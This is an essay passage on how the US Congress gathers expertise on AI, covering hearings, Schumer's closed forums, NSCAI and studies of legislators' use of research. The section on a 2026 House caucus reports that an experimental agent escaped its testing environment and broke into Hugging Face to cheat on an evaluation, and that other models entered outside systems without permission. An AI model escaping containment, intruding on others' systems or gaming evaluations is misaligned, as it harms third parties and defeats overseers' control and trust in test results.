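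Committee members change a bill's text at markup, not at hearings. The chair normally chooses the text they start from, which may be a new draft that no witness has seen. A committee can also approve a bill without holding a hearing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) points out. Testimony therefore affects a bill only if it changes what members or their staff decide to write.

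House rules require only a limited record of how hearings influence bills. When the House debates a bill under a special rule, which sets the terms of debate, the committee must usually name in its report at least one hearing that it used to develop or consider the bill (Hudiburg and Davis, *House Committee Reports*, 2022). It doesn't have to identify which witness influenced which clause.

### Six decades of witnesses

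Ban and colleagues collected records of 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018 and sorted the witnesses by employer into 18 types. Executive agencies supplied 25 per cent of the witnesses. Companies, trade associations and farm groups together supplied 17 per cent, and universities and think tanks about 8 per cent.

Congress now hears from far fewer people than it used to. House committees called 29,665 witnesses in the Congress of 1977–78, and the total for both chambers has since fallen to about a fifth of its peak. One likely reason is that Congress, which had added subcommittees in the 1970s, cut many in 1995, leaving fewer to hold hearings. Ban and colleagues suggest that the number also fell because party leaders took power from committee chairs and members spent more time raising money. Over the same decades, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks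 gradually rose, while the shares from local governments and membership associations fell.

To find out who provides policy analysis, Ban and colleagues counted words linked to reasoning and information-seeking in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The gap was small. In testimony of average length, an official would use only about 32 more of these words than a private citizen. Word counts are also a crude measure, because a bad argument can contain the same words as a good one. Ban, Park and You (2022) later replaced the word list with human judgements, partly because the list weighted every word equally and could not distinguish between different meanings of a word.

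Committees invited more witnesses, and more varied ones, to hearings on a particular bill. They turned to unions, trade associations and membership groups, which can tell legislators who will support or oppose the bill. At hearings without a bill, more of the witnesses were officials and researchers, but more also came from individual companies. Companies therefore tend to testify about a new technology like AI while legislators are still forming their views.

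The study measures variety as 1 − Σ*s*ᵢ², where *s*ᵢ is the share of witnesses who belong to type *i*. The Senate's AI hearing of May 2023 had two company witnesses and one professor, so it scores 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or 4/9. The July 2023 hearing had two professors and one company witness and gets the same score, although a senator might learn quite different things from it.

Party politics also affects whom committees invite. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of witnesses from executive agencies was 2.6 percentage points lower, while the share from universities and think tanks was two points higher, an increase of about a fifth. The share of officials fell mainly in hearings on subjects the president had emphasised in State of the Union addresses. Committees were apparently willing to lose some of their best-informed witnesses to avoid giving the other party's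 president a platform. This may give independent researchers more chances to testify, but partisanship is a poor reason for a committee to hear less from the government's own AI testers.

Ban, Park and You argue in *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025) that committees also need their own staff and other resources to make good use of outside experts. They cite as evidence the drop in research witnesses after the Office of Technology Assessment closed.

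### How members treat the scientists they invite

In *Scientists in Congress* (2026), the same three political scientists, Ban, Park and You, examined what happens when researchers testify. They extended the records to 760,000 witnesses up to 2022 and analysed members' questions in transcripts from 1997 to 2018. They measured how far members engaged with the analysis and how much they grandstanded, which Park had earlier defined as using a hearing to send the public a political message about an issue or a party.

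Members of both parties grandstanded more when they questioned researchers, particularly when the researchers came from think tanks or the subject was polarised. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis, especially when the witness came from a university. Members whose constituents had less formal education also tended to grandstand more towards researchers.

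Some of this may result from how committees choose witnesses, since a party can invite a researcher because the other side will object. The transcripts also end before Congress began its main work on AI. Still, the results suggest that an alignment researcher who testifies should expect some members to use their questions to state a position rather than to get information.

### The Senate hearings of 2023

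The best-known AI hearing took place on 16 May 2023. Richard Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened by playing a warning about technology that "outpaces regulation" in what sounded like his own voice, then revealed that AI had produced both the voice and the words. The three witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticises AI companies (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

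Altman told the senators that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks" of powerful AI (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. He also wanted safety standards that tested for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts.

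Marcus wanted a safety review, like the one for new medicines, before companies released a model widely. Montgomery disagreed with the licensing approach and argued that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk.

Kennedy then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run such an agency. Altman replied that he loved his current job, but offered to send Kennedy names of people who could do it. Although the exchange was light-hearted, a senator had asked the head of a company to suggest who should regulate it.

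The law firm Pillsbury names Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of an agency. Altman also said that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). This would spare small firms, but it did not answer the worry that licensing protects the leading companies. Senators needed someone other than Altman to explain how much licensing would hinder competitors.

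People without an invitation could still write to the subcommittee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), includes letters from Stability AI, which developed image generators, the campaign group Public Knowledge, the engineers' association IEEE-USA and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union. Rivals and employees can use letters to put evidence in front of staff, but senators can't ask follow-up questions as they can at a hearing.

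The same subcommittee met again on 25 July, with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. This hearing came much closer to discussing alignment. Amodei said that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Current models could supply only some of the missing steps, but he expected that within two or three years models might let many more people carry out large attacks. He asked Congress to protect the supply of chips, require tests of powerful new models and fund research into better tests.

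The warning depended on an internal study that Anthropic had good security reasons not to publish in full, so senators could not easily have other experts check it. The two professors could at least say whether it seemed plausible.

Russell suggested prohibiting certain behaviour, such as an AI system copying itself or breaking into other computers. A developer who could not guarantee that a system would obey these rules would have to keep it off the market. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so lawmakers don't need to understand how the model works. But someone has to decide what counts as a guarantee, and alignment researchers do not yet have an agreed method for providing one.

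### Schumer's closed forums

Senator Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. From September to December 2023, he and Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young held nine "AI Insight Forums". More than 150 people took part, but the press and public could not attend.

The first forum, on 13 September, attracted the most criticism. Of about 22 guests, at least 11 ran or had run technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Three led trade unions and one represented the film studios. Most of the others came from civil rights groups, non-profits and universities, among them Deborah Raji, who later criticised the Horizon fellowships. Company leaders made up about half the guests, whereas businesses of all kinds had supplied 17 per cent of witnesses in the historical records.

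Hawley stayed away and complained that the Senate was inviting monopolists to advise it and then shutting the public out. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that billionaires were lobbying senators who could not question them. At the first forum, senators listened and submitted written questions while Schumer and Rounds moderated. A sceptical senator therefore could not keep asking until a witness answered, which is one of the main advantages of a hearing.

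Schumer defended the closed forums by saying that people would speak more frankly without cameras and that guests who disagreed could argue with each other directly. The findings on grandstanding give this some support. More than 60 senators came to the first forum, far more than would attend a subcommittee hearing. Committees also continued to hold public hearings alongside the forums.

The organisers published no transcript, so it is hard to tell whether people spoke more frankly in private. Attendees told reporters about one technical dispute. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, said his group had got Meta's freely downloadable model Llama 2 to explain how to make a biological weapon. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that such instructions were already on the internet. Experts can test whether the model gave someone more help than a search engine,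 and the answer is central to any rule on releasing models openly. But biologists who were not at the forum could not examine either man's evidence.

The later forums drew more widely on universities and campaign groups. The organisers of one in December first called it "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", then softened the title to "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". It was probably the most direct discussion of alignment that senators had arranged. Its guests included Russell, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about losing control of AI, as well as Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who considers such fears greatly exaggerated.

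The organisers also published written statements from forum participants online. Outsiders could use these to check some of the claims, but could not see how the claims held up when another participant challenged them. The organisers could have kept the conversation private and still published a list of the disputed technical questions, with evidence from each side.

### The roadmap and the task force

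On 15 May 2024, Schumer and the other three senators published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, their roadmap for Senate policy. They called for federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach at least $32 billion a year. On safety, they asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when the government should require tests before a model's release. They also suggested that committees look into a centre where companies and the government could share information about AI risks, and into standards for commercial audits.

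The roadmap contained no bill text and did not propose a licensing agency. Its supporters could say that Senate committees should write the laws because they know their own subjects. Critics in civil society thought months of meetings had produced generous plans for research funding and only vague requests on harm. The criticism is fair on safety, because the roadmap raised the question of when testing should be compulsory but left others to answer it. Answering it would have required the detailed technical work that the forums seemed designed to begin.

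The House set up a task force on AI with 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, chaired by Republican Jay Obernolte and co-chaired by Democrat Ted Lieu. It consulted more than 100 experts and published a report of over 250 pages in December 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The task force favored adding rules gradually and relying on agencies that already regulate medicine, finance and other sectors. This approach suits AI tools with a specific use, but no existing agency was responsible for a general-purpose model that might deceive its developer.

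### Ideas that came back in later bills

Licensing was the proposal legislators took up most quickly. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that would have required developers of advanced models to obtain a licence from an independent body. Blumenthal told witnesses that month that he could trace proposals in the framework to their comments, which makes a connection with Altman's testimony plausible.

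Altman's support did not last. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies released AI would be disastrous for America's lead. A company can have good reasons to change its position, but a committee that adopts an idea because the industry endorsed it may lose its best argument for the idea if the industry withdraws its support.

The idea of testing AI models for dangerous abilities persisted. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit their most advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The tests would cover misuse and loss of control, which Altman, Amodei and Russell had all discussed in 2023. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Altman had mentioned computing power as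 a possible threshold in May 2023, but said he would prefer one based on a model's abilities. The bill's figure more likely came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used the same one, than from the hearing.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced measures to improve the government's ability to test frontier AI (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026). Another 2026 bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would track how well frontier models can do AI research on their own (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released their draft framework for public comment before introducing it (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

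These similarities show which ideas remained in circulation, but they aren't proof that senators learned them at a hearing, because researchers and companies were promoting the same proposals in papers and private meetings. Successive drafts of a bill would be better evidence if they showed a change that staff made after a witness identified a mistake.

### A House caucus for AI incidents

On 19 November 2026, Representatives George Whitesides (D), Don Beyer (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 other founding members, seven of them Republicans. Smalley considers the Republican membership notable because the White House opposes regulating AI (*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026).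 Obernolte and Lieu, who led the House task force, both joined.

The founders were reacting partly to events that summer. In July an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. No human had told it to do this. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Three years earlier, Russell had asked senators to prohibit this kind of behaviour.

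After a significant incident, the caucus plans to gather AI developers, technical experts and government officials to brief members and staff and identify possible responses. It will also connect congressional offices with outside experts, support bills and give members who do not sit on the relevant committees a way to contribute. These briefings could be much quicker than a hearing and would reach members while they were paying attention.

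A caucus is an informal group that cannot approve a bill or issue a subpoena, so developers would attend voluntarily and decide how much to reveal. In the first days after an incident, the company whose model caused it may be the only source of detailed evidence. An organisation whose systems an AI agent had entered, as Hugging Face's were, would be a useful witness, because it has its own records and no reason to protect the developer. If its account conflicted with the developer's, the caucus would have to persuade a committee to demand the documents. The founders' announcement does not define a significant incident, commit the caucus to publishing what it learns or explain how it will choose its experts.

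## Studies of whether research changes what legislators do

Like fellowships and support agencies, the caucus's plan to have experts brief members of Congress rests on the assumption that legislators who hear from experts will act differently. Over the past decade, social scientists have tested this assumption by giving research to randomly selected politicians and comparing them with the rest. The experiments described here concerned child welfare, the pandemic, veterans and local taxes, not AI.

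What counts as success depends on how a legislator uses the research. Scholars call the use instrumental when research directly informs a decision, conceptual when it changes how someone understands a problem, and tactical when someone cites it to justify a position they already hold or to attack someone else's. A senator who learns that a common safety test misses some dangerous behaviour might rewrite a clause that relies on the test, become more sceptical of test results in general, or quote the finding to support a bill introduced months earlier. All three uses could leave the same citation in the public record, so it matters what each study measured.

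### Counting research in bills and posts

In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) report what they believe was the first randomised trial of a way to get Congress to use more research. The trial, which began in 2019, dealt with child and family policy. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme that connects offices with academics, or to a group that only received publicly available research materials. They also randomly assigned 226 researchers either to the programme or to a standard course on dealing with policymakers.

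In the programme, a trained policy associate first meets a congressional office's staff and asks about their goals and what evidence would help. The organisers then recruit researchers who know the relevant subjects, teach them how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow, and match a small team with each office. After a first meeting, the staff can ask the researchers for a fact sheet, a briefing, testimony or comments on a draft bill. Staff seem to want this help. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten offices made 79 requests in an earlier pilot.

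To measure the effect on legislation, the team read the bills and resolutions on children and families that the 96 offices had introduced and looked for research language, which included references to studies, statistical results and peer-reviewed papers, and calls for new research. In the six months after the programme began, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained research language. About 23 per cent more offices in the programme than in the control group introduced at least one bill with research language, and about 21 per cent fewer introduced a bill without any. The two groups were equally likely to introduce any bill on children and families, so the programme seems to have affected the bills' content and not their number.

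The team also surveyed staff about how much they valued each kind of use. Staff in the programme rated conceptual use 7 per cent higher than the control group did, but the two groups did not clearly differ on instrumental or tactical use. The trial is therefore better evidence that the programme changed how staff thought about research than that research changed their decisions. The count of bills can't show whether research changed decisions, because it treats a bill that calls for a study the same as one that relies on a study, and a sponsor can add a citation to a clause that was already finished. The coders did not judge whether the research would make a bill work better, and six months was too short to see which bills became law. The programme's developers also ran the trial, so an independent replication would be valuable.

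Crowley and Scott also report, in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (2023), that federal bills on behavioural health were over three times more likely to become law if they explicitly referred to scientific evidence. But members with experienced staff probably cite more research and pass more bills, so adding citations to a weak bill might not help it.

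Many of the same researchers then tried a cheaper method. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) tested SCOPE, in which academics email short fact sheets to state legislators and offer to answer questions. The organisers chose subjects that legislative staff had recently asked about. Between March 2020 and March 2021, 3,034 legislators on health committees and their staff received up to 75 emails each, while a control group of 1,016 legislators received none. Each mailing led on average to two substantial exchanges, such as a request for a meeting.

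The outcome was what legislators wrote on social media. A database searched their posts about Covid-19 for roughly 200 phrases associated with research, and legislators in the email group produced 24 per cent more posts containing one. In absolute terms this is a small change, from an average of 1.4 posts per legislator to 1.6 over 16 months, and about 70 per cent of legislators wrote no such posts at all. The emails increased posts that mentioned data or research-based concepts, such as risk factors. Posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell by 69 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 31 per cent, apparently because the ratio between the groups was 0.31.)

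SCOPE shows that emails can change how politicians talk, but the change could reflect conceptual or tactical use of the research. A legislator who already opposed mask rules could have used statistics from a fact sheet in a post defending that view, and the search would have counted it. Scott and colleagues did not check whether the posts described research correctly. Since the control group received nothing, the trial can't show whether the careful choice of subjects worked better than an ordinary mailing list. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) tested different versions of research emails to state legislators and found that the parties responded differently, so one version may not suit everyone.

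### When research changed a decision

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) tested whether a short briefing could affect legislators' public decisions to cosponsor bills. Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans caucus in an unnamed southern state legislature. In 2015 he prepared one-page reports on 16 real bills, each covering the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost. He then met 76 legislators, almost all in person, and briefed each one on four bills chosen at random. He told them that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

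This design gave Zelizer 1,216 legislator-bill pairs to compare. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 per cent of the others. That is about one extra cosponsor for every 20 briefings on a bill, or roughly every five meetings, since each meeting covered four bills. The effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor, which most legislators would have known about anyway. This suggests that the briefings did more than make legislators aware that a bill existed. When Zelizer repeated the experiment the next year, the information also spread between legislators who shared an office. He said on the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that the effect on a briefed legislator's officemate was about 60 per cent as large as the direct effect.

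Briefings had little effect on legislators who rarely cosponsored the bill author's legislation on other subjects. Among legislators who did so at an average rate, a briefing raised cosponsorship of the bill from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent. This fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying, in which information helps legislators act on aims they already have. The legislators' use of the research was still instrumental, because they had not yet taken a position on the bill.

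One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected only after the briefings. Legislators who had heard about this bill were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it than legislators who had not, and 17 points less likely to vote for it. This result is only suggestive, because Zelizer singled the bill out after seeing what had happened to it and because the result rests on one vote by 76 people. Still, it is the best sign in these experiments that legislators can use technical information to reject a proposal as well as to support one.

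In later experiments in two states, described in *Limits of Lobbying*, a non-partisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than professional lobbyists or a passionate member of the public did. Zelizer also tested group discussion in bipartisan caucuses. Talking about a bill doubled legislators' support for it but seldom changed the bill, according to *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*, a summary of that work. The new AI caucus in the House might similarly attract cosponsors for bills without improving their text.

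The strongest evidence that research can change policy comes from local government in Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the country's national association of municipalities. At its 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, they invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. The session covered what the letters should contain and how much they had raised tax payments in several rigorous studies. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder had increased compliance by 10 per cent.

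Interviewers telephoned the mayors and their tax officials 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the control group, 32 per cent of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect of an invitation was closer to 4 points. The 10-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly zero to 21 points. But tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to give a flattering answer, reported an increase of the same size.

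This was instrumental use, though in favourable conditions. The letters were cheap, easy to send and uncontroversial, and a mayor could adopt them without assembling a majority. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well.

A second experiment by the same team examined how 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, weighed evidence about programmes for young children. The officials estimated the effect of such a programme, saw the result of one study and then estimated again. On average their estimates moved towards the study's result, although about a quarter of the officials did not change theirs. They showed no general tendency to favour findings that confirmed their views.

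The officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but the difference was much too small. If *π* is the weight that someone gives a study and 1 − *π* the weight they give their earlier belief, then on simple assumptions *π* / (1 − *π*) should rise in proportion to the study's size. One American study was 38 times as large as another, but the officials' ratio for it was only about five times as high. Politicians who weigh evidence this way will listen to research, but they may give a single striking result far more weight than it deserves.

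### Research that supports a position

Outside experiments, politicians and their staff choose what to read. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) analysed the scientific references in 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from think tanks with a clear political leaning. Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science when Democrats controlled the committee as when Republicans did. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

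The parties also cited different research. Both parties had cited 31 per cent of the papers with at least two citations in committee documents, compared with the 59 per cent that Furnas and colleagues would expect if party made no difference. The gap remained when they compared documents on the same subject. In documents on the minimum wage, for example, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited papers on how a higher minimum affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited almost nothing but papers on jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents.

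Trust may explain part of this. In a survey of about 3,500 people who work in or around government, such as congressional staff, officials and lobbyists, 96 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans said they at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge.

The citation counts are limited evidence about legislators themselves. Most of the text in hearing documents comes from witnesses, so some of the difference between the parties must reflect whom each party invites. Furnas and colleagues also note that they cannot tell from their data whether research informed a position or was found afterwards to defend it.

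Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2023) asked staff about this directly in *Science communication in Congress*. Between 2017 and 2019 they interviewed congressional staff who worked on energy, natural resources and science, 42 of them with a fixed set of questions, and surveyed 68 scientists on congressional fellowships. Participants named the five main issues they worked on and said whether their office already had a position on each. The researchers called the use of science "strategic" when it supported an established position, which is close to tactical use, and "substantive" when it helped to form a new or changing position, which could include instrumental and conceptual use.

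Strategic use was far more common than substantive use. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary of the study, puts strategic use at 73 per cent and substantive use at 19 per cent among staff, and at 68 and 18 per cent among fellows. The similarity is surprising because the researchers had expected a fellow's year in the office to allow deeper work on issues, according to the Evidence & Policy Blog's *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking* (2024). Fellows met fewer obstacles in finding and understanding science, but 58 per cent said other considerations had outweighed it.

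These figures probably overstate how often Congress as a whole uses science to defend settled positions, since energy and the environment are among its most polarised subjects. But participants were describing their own work, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they looked for evidence after the decision. Strategic use can still improve a law. Most staff used science to develop or amend legislation even when their office's position was fixed. A senator already committed to testing AI models, for instance, still has to decide which models to test and which tests to use.

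Staff had the most trouble when their office had no position. Then, 94 per cent said they lacked time, compared with 67 per cent when the office had a position to defend. More of them also struggled to find information or did not know whom to ask. As with committee hearings, specialists can help most early on, when staff are least likely to know of them.

### How far the results apply to alignment

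The Brazilian presenter could tell mayors what reminder letters had achieved elsewhere, but an alignment researcher can't say anything comparable about licensing AI developers or requiring tests before release, because governments have little experience with either. The researcher can still explain how models behave, what a test measures and how a developer might pass it without making the model safe. Conceptual use is therefore the most realistic aim for now, and it was the only kind of use that congressional staff came to value more in the trial by Crowley and colleagues.

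Organised opposition is a bigger problem. Of the 579 lobbyists registered in the legislature where Zelizer worked, none represented veterans' groups, and no committee specialised in veterans' affairs. His briefings were probably the only detailed information many legislators received about those bills. A member of Congress who hears from an alignment researcher may also hear from an AI company's own scientists. The trials in Congress and Brazil, SCOPE, and Zelizer's first experiment did not test how politicians respond to conflicting advice from experts. Encouragingly, a non-partisan staffer had an advantage over lobbyists, which suggests that the same advice might carry more weight from a support agency than from a campaign group.

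The organisers of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration choose which researchers a legislative office meets. In a similar programme for AI, that choice could largely determine the advice an office gets on alignment, because experts disagree about it. Such a programme would need to publish how it chose its researchers, or send each office researchers who disagree with each other.

*Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) found that papers cited by both parties tend to be older and more prominent than other papers cited in policy documents, and are less often preprints, which researchers post before peer review. In computer science, the parties cited only 20 to 25 per cent as many papers in common as chance would predict, compared with about half as many in economics. Much alignment research is recent computer science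 that first appears as preprints. The computer science figure doesn't show that alignment research is already partisan, because it covers the whole field and the policy documents were written before Congress paid much attention to frontier AI. But a sponsor who wants support from both parties should probably not rely on a recent preprint.

These results suggest that research is unlikely to change the mind of a legislator who firmly opposes regulating AI. It has a better chance of influencing technical clauses, such as the definition of a frontier model or the list of incidents a company must report. AI is now a prominent issue, but few voters or party leaders have a view on such details, so these clauses are more like the veterans' bills than the question of whether to regulate AI at all. Companies do have views on these details, though, and will send people to argue for them.

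Researchers could test whether technical review improves AI bills by offering a specialist's review to a random half of the offices drafting them. A bipartisan panel that did not know which offices had received a review could then judge whether each bill's definitions covered the models its sponsor meant to cover. Citation counts would be a poor measure of whether the reviews had helped.

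## Two expert panels on AI: one that drafted laws and one that summarised evidence

A legislator briefed by one specialist may hear the opposite from the next visitor. A panel is harder to contradict, because its members have already resolved some of their disagreements. Governments have set up two prominent panels on AI with almost opposite instructions. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president from 2018 to 2021, wrote many of its recommendations as draft laws. The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, summarises research for governments and recommends no policy.

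### Fifteen commissioners and a defence bill

Congress created the commission in the defence act for fiscal year 2019 and told it to consider how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security. The chair and the senior minority member of the armed forces, intelligence and commerce committees in each chamber picked one commissioner each, filling 12 of the 15 seats. The secretary of defence chose two more and the secretary of commerce one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, became chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, became vice-chair.

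The Office of Technology Assessment had suffered because few members of Congress felt any stake in it. For NSCAI, by contrast, leaders of both parties on the committees that would receive its proposals had each chosen a commissioner. They were free to choose people from industry, and they did. The members named in NSCAI's *Final Report* include Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andrew Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google. All four companies sell computing services to the government.

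The commission sent Congress proposals in batches during 2020 and published its final report in March 2021. The report's 16 chapters came with "Blueprints for Action", which set out the steps each agency should take. NSCAI said it had been as specific as it could, even supplying draft legislation and executive orders. The appendices included bill text and a table of recommended funding.

Commissioners then stayed on to promote the proposals. According to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*, they focused on getting specific ones into the next defence act. That was a shrewd choice, since Congress passes a defence act every year and a clause in it is unlikely to fail for lack of time. Ready-made text from an official body gives a busy committee a large subsidy of the kind Hall and Deardorff describe, because staff don't have to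 turn an idea into law and the sponsor can say that a bipartisan commission wrote it.

One proposal shows how much a recommendation could change before it became law. In March 2020 the commission recommended a steering committee on emerging technology so that the armed forces and the intelligence agencies would plan together. The deputy secretary of defence, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking official in national intelligence would lead it jointly. Section 236 of the defence act for fiscal year 2021 authorised a committee with the same name, but did not require the secretary of defence to set it up, and the listed members all came from the Pentagon. In its final report, two months after the act, the commission still recommended that the intelligence agencies share the leadership.

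That counts as a success if Congress only had to accept the idea, but as a partial failure if it had to accept the design, so any total of enacted recommendations depends on the counting rule. Other clauses apparently survived intact. A December 2022 news story, reposted by the blogger plawiuk (2022), says that some of the commission's language "later passed word for word". Warren (2022), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to the secretary of defence, notes that the Senate's version of one defence bill added $75 million for carrying out the commission's recommendations. The letter also quotes Schmidt as saying that the commission helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion". Schmidt chaired the commission, and the bill was very large and had many other supporters, so his boast is weak evidence of what the commission itself achieved.

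The commission's most durable contribution may have been its target of $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research by 2026. Three years later, Senator Schumer's roadmap repeated the figure and credited the commission. The senators had no equally specific proposal on safety testing to draw on.

### Opening the commission's meetings

The commission held all its meetings in private for its first year. In September 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, asked for access to the commission's meetings and papers, and it sued two weeks later. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission, which therefore had to release existing records on request.

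The government then used this defeat to argue against the rest of the case. A second law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, requires many advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers without waiting for a request. The government argued that a body could not be both an agency under the first law and an advisory committee under the second. McFadden, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, rejected this argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He compared the commission to Janus, the two-faced Roman god, because it had to look backward by handing over old records and forward by publishing its work as it went along.

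The government's other argument matters more for future panels. The second law exempts committees made up wholly of full-time or "permanent part-time" federal employees, and the government argued that the commission qualified because the statute had made its members federal employees. McFadden found that they were neither permanent nor part-time in the relevant sense. They all had other jobs, the full commission met about every other month, and it had a fixed end date. If he had accepted the government's argument, agencies could have avoided the law by hiring private citizens for a few days of meetings.

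EPIC says the rulings forced the commission to hold public meetings and hand over thousands of pages, and the two sides settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). But the second ruling came in June 2020, nine months before the final report and after the commission had sent Congress its first batch of proposals, including the steering committee. Outsiders could observe the later work but had to reconstruct the earlier work from documents.

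### Schmidt's investments

While he was chairman, Schmidt made several direct investments in AI start-ups, including Beacon, which uses AI to help shippers manage freight. CNBC reported this in October 2022 from a database of company investments, in an article reposted by Newsio. Walter Shaub, an ethics specialist at the Project On Government Oversight, told CNBC that the investments were "absolutely" a conflict of interest. The summary of Warren's letter published by her office (Office of Senator Warren, 2022) says that companies Schmidt had invested in won defence contracts worth millions of dollars, and that his investments and the lack of disclosure made the boards he sat on look like a tool for "influence-peddling and profiteering".

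CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule or law, and noted that the commission was by design a group of industry participants. The second point defends Schmidt more than it defends the commission, since it means Congress chose to take advice from people who stood to gain. The commission said it had consulted ethicists, academics and others with a wide range of views. Even EPIC credited the final report with urging important safeguards on the government's use of AI.

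The known facts do not amount to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. More federal spending on AI would tend to raise the value of AI companies, including Schmidt's. But Congress had asked how to advance AI, and a commission with no investors might well have asked for more money too. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* criticises Schmidt for links to Chinese AI, including a $17 million investment by his private foundation in 2019, when the commission was pressing the United States to stay ahead of China. This further complicates the charge of capture, because on China his financial interests were at odds with his advice.

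Outsiders had no good way to settle the matter. Schmidt filed a 38-page disclosure of possible financial conflicts, far longer than any other commissioner's, and the government withheld all of it when EPIC requested the records. EPIC also reports that Schmidt, Work and the commission's executive director later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private successor paid for by a Schmidt fund. The open-meetings law that EPIC had fought to apply to the commission does not cover private organisations.

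### Who nominates and who writes

The International AI Safety Report resulted from the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the report and still provides much of the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026.

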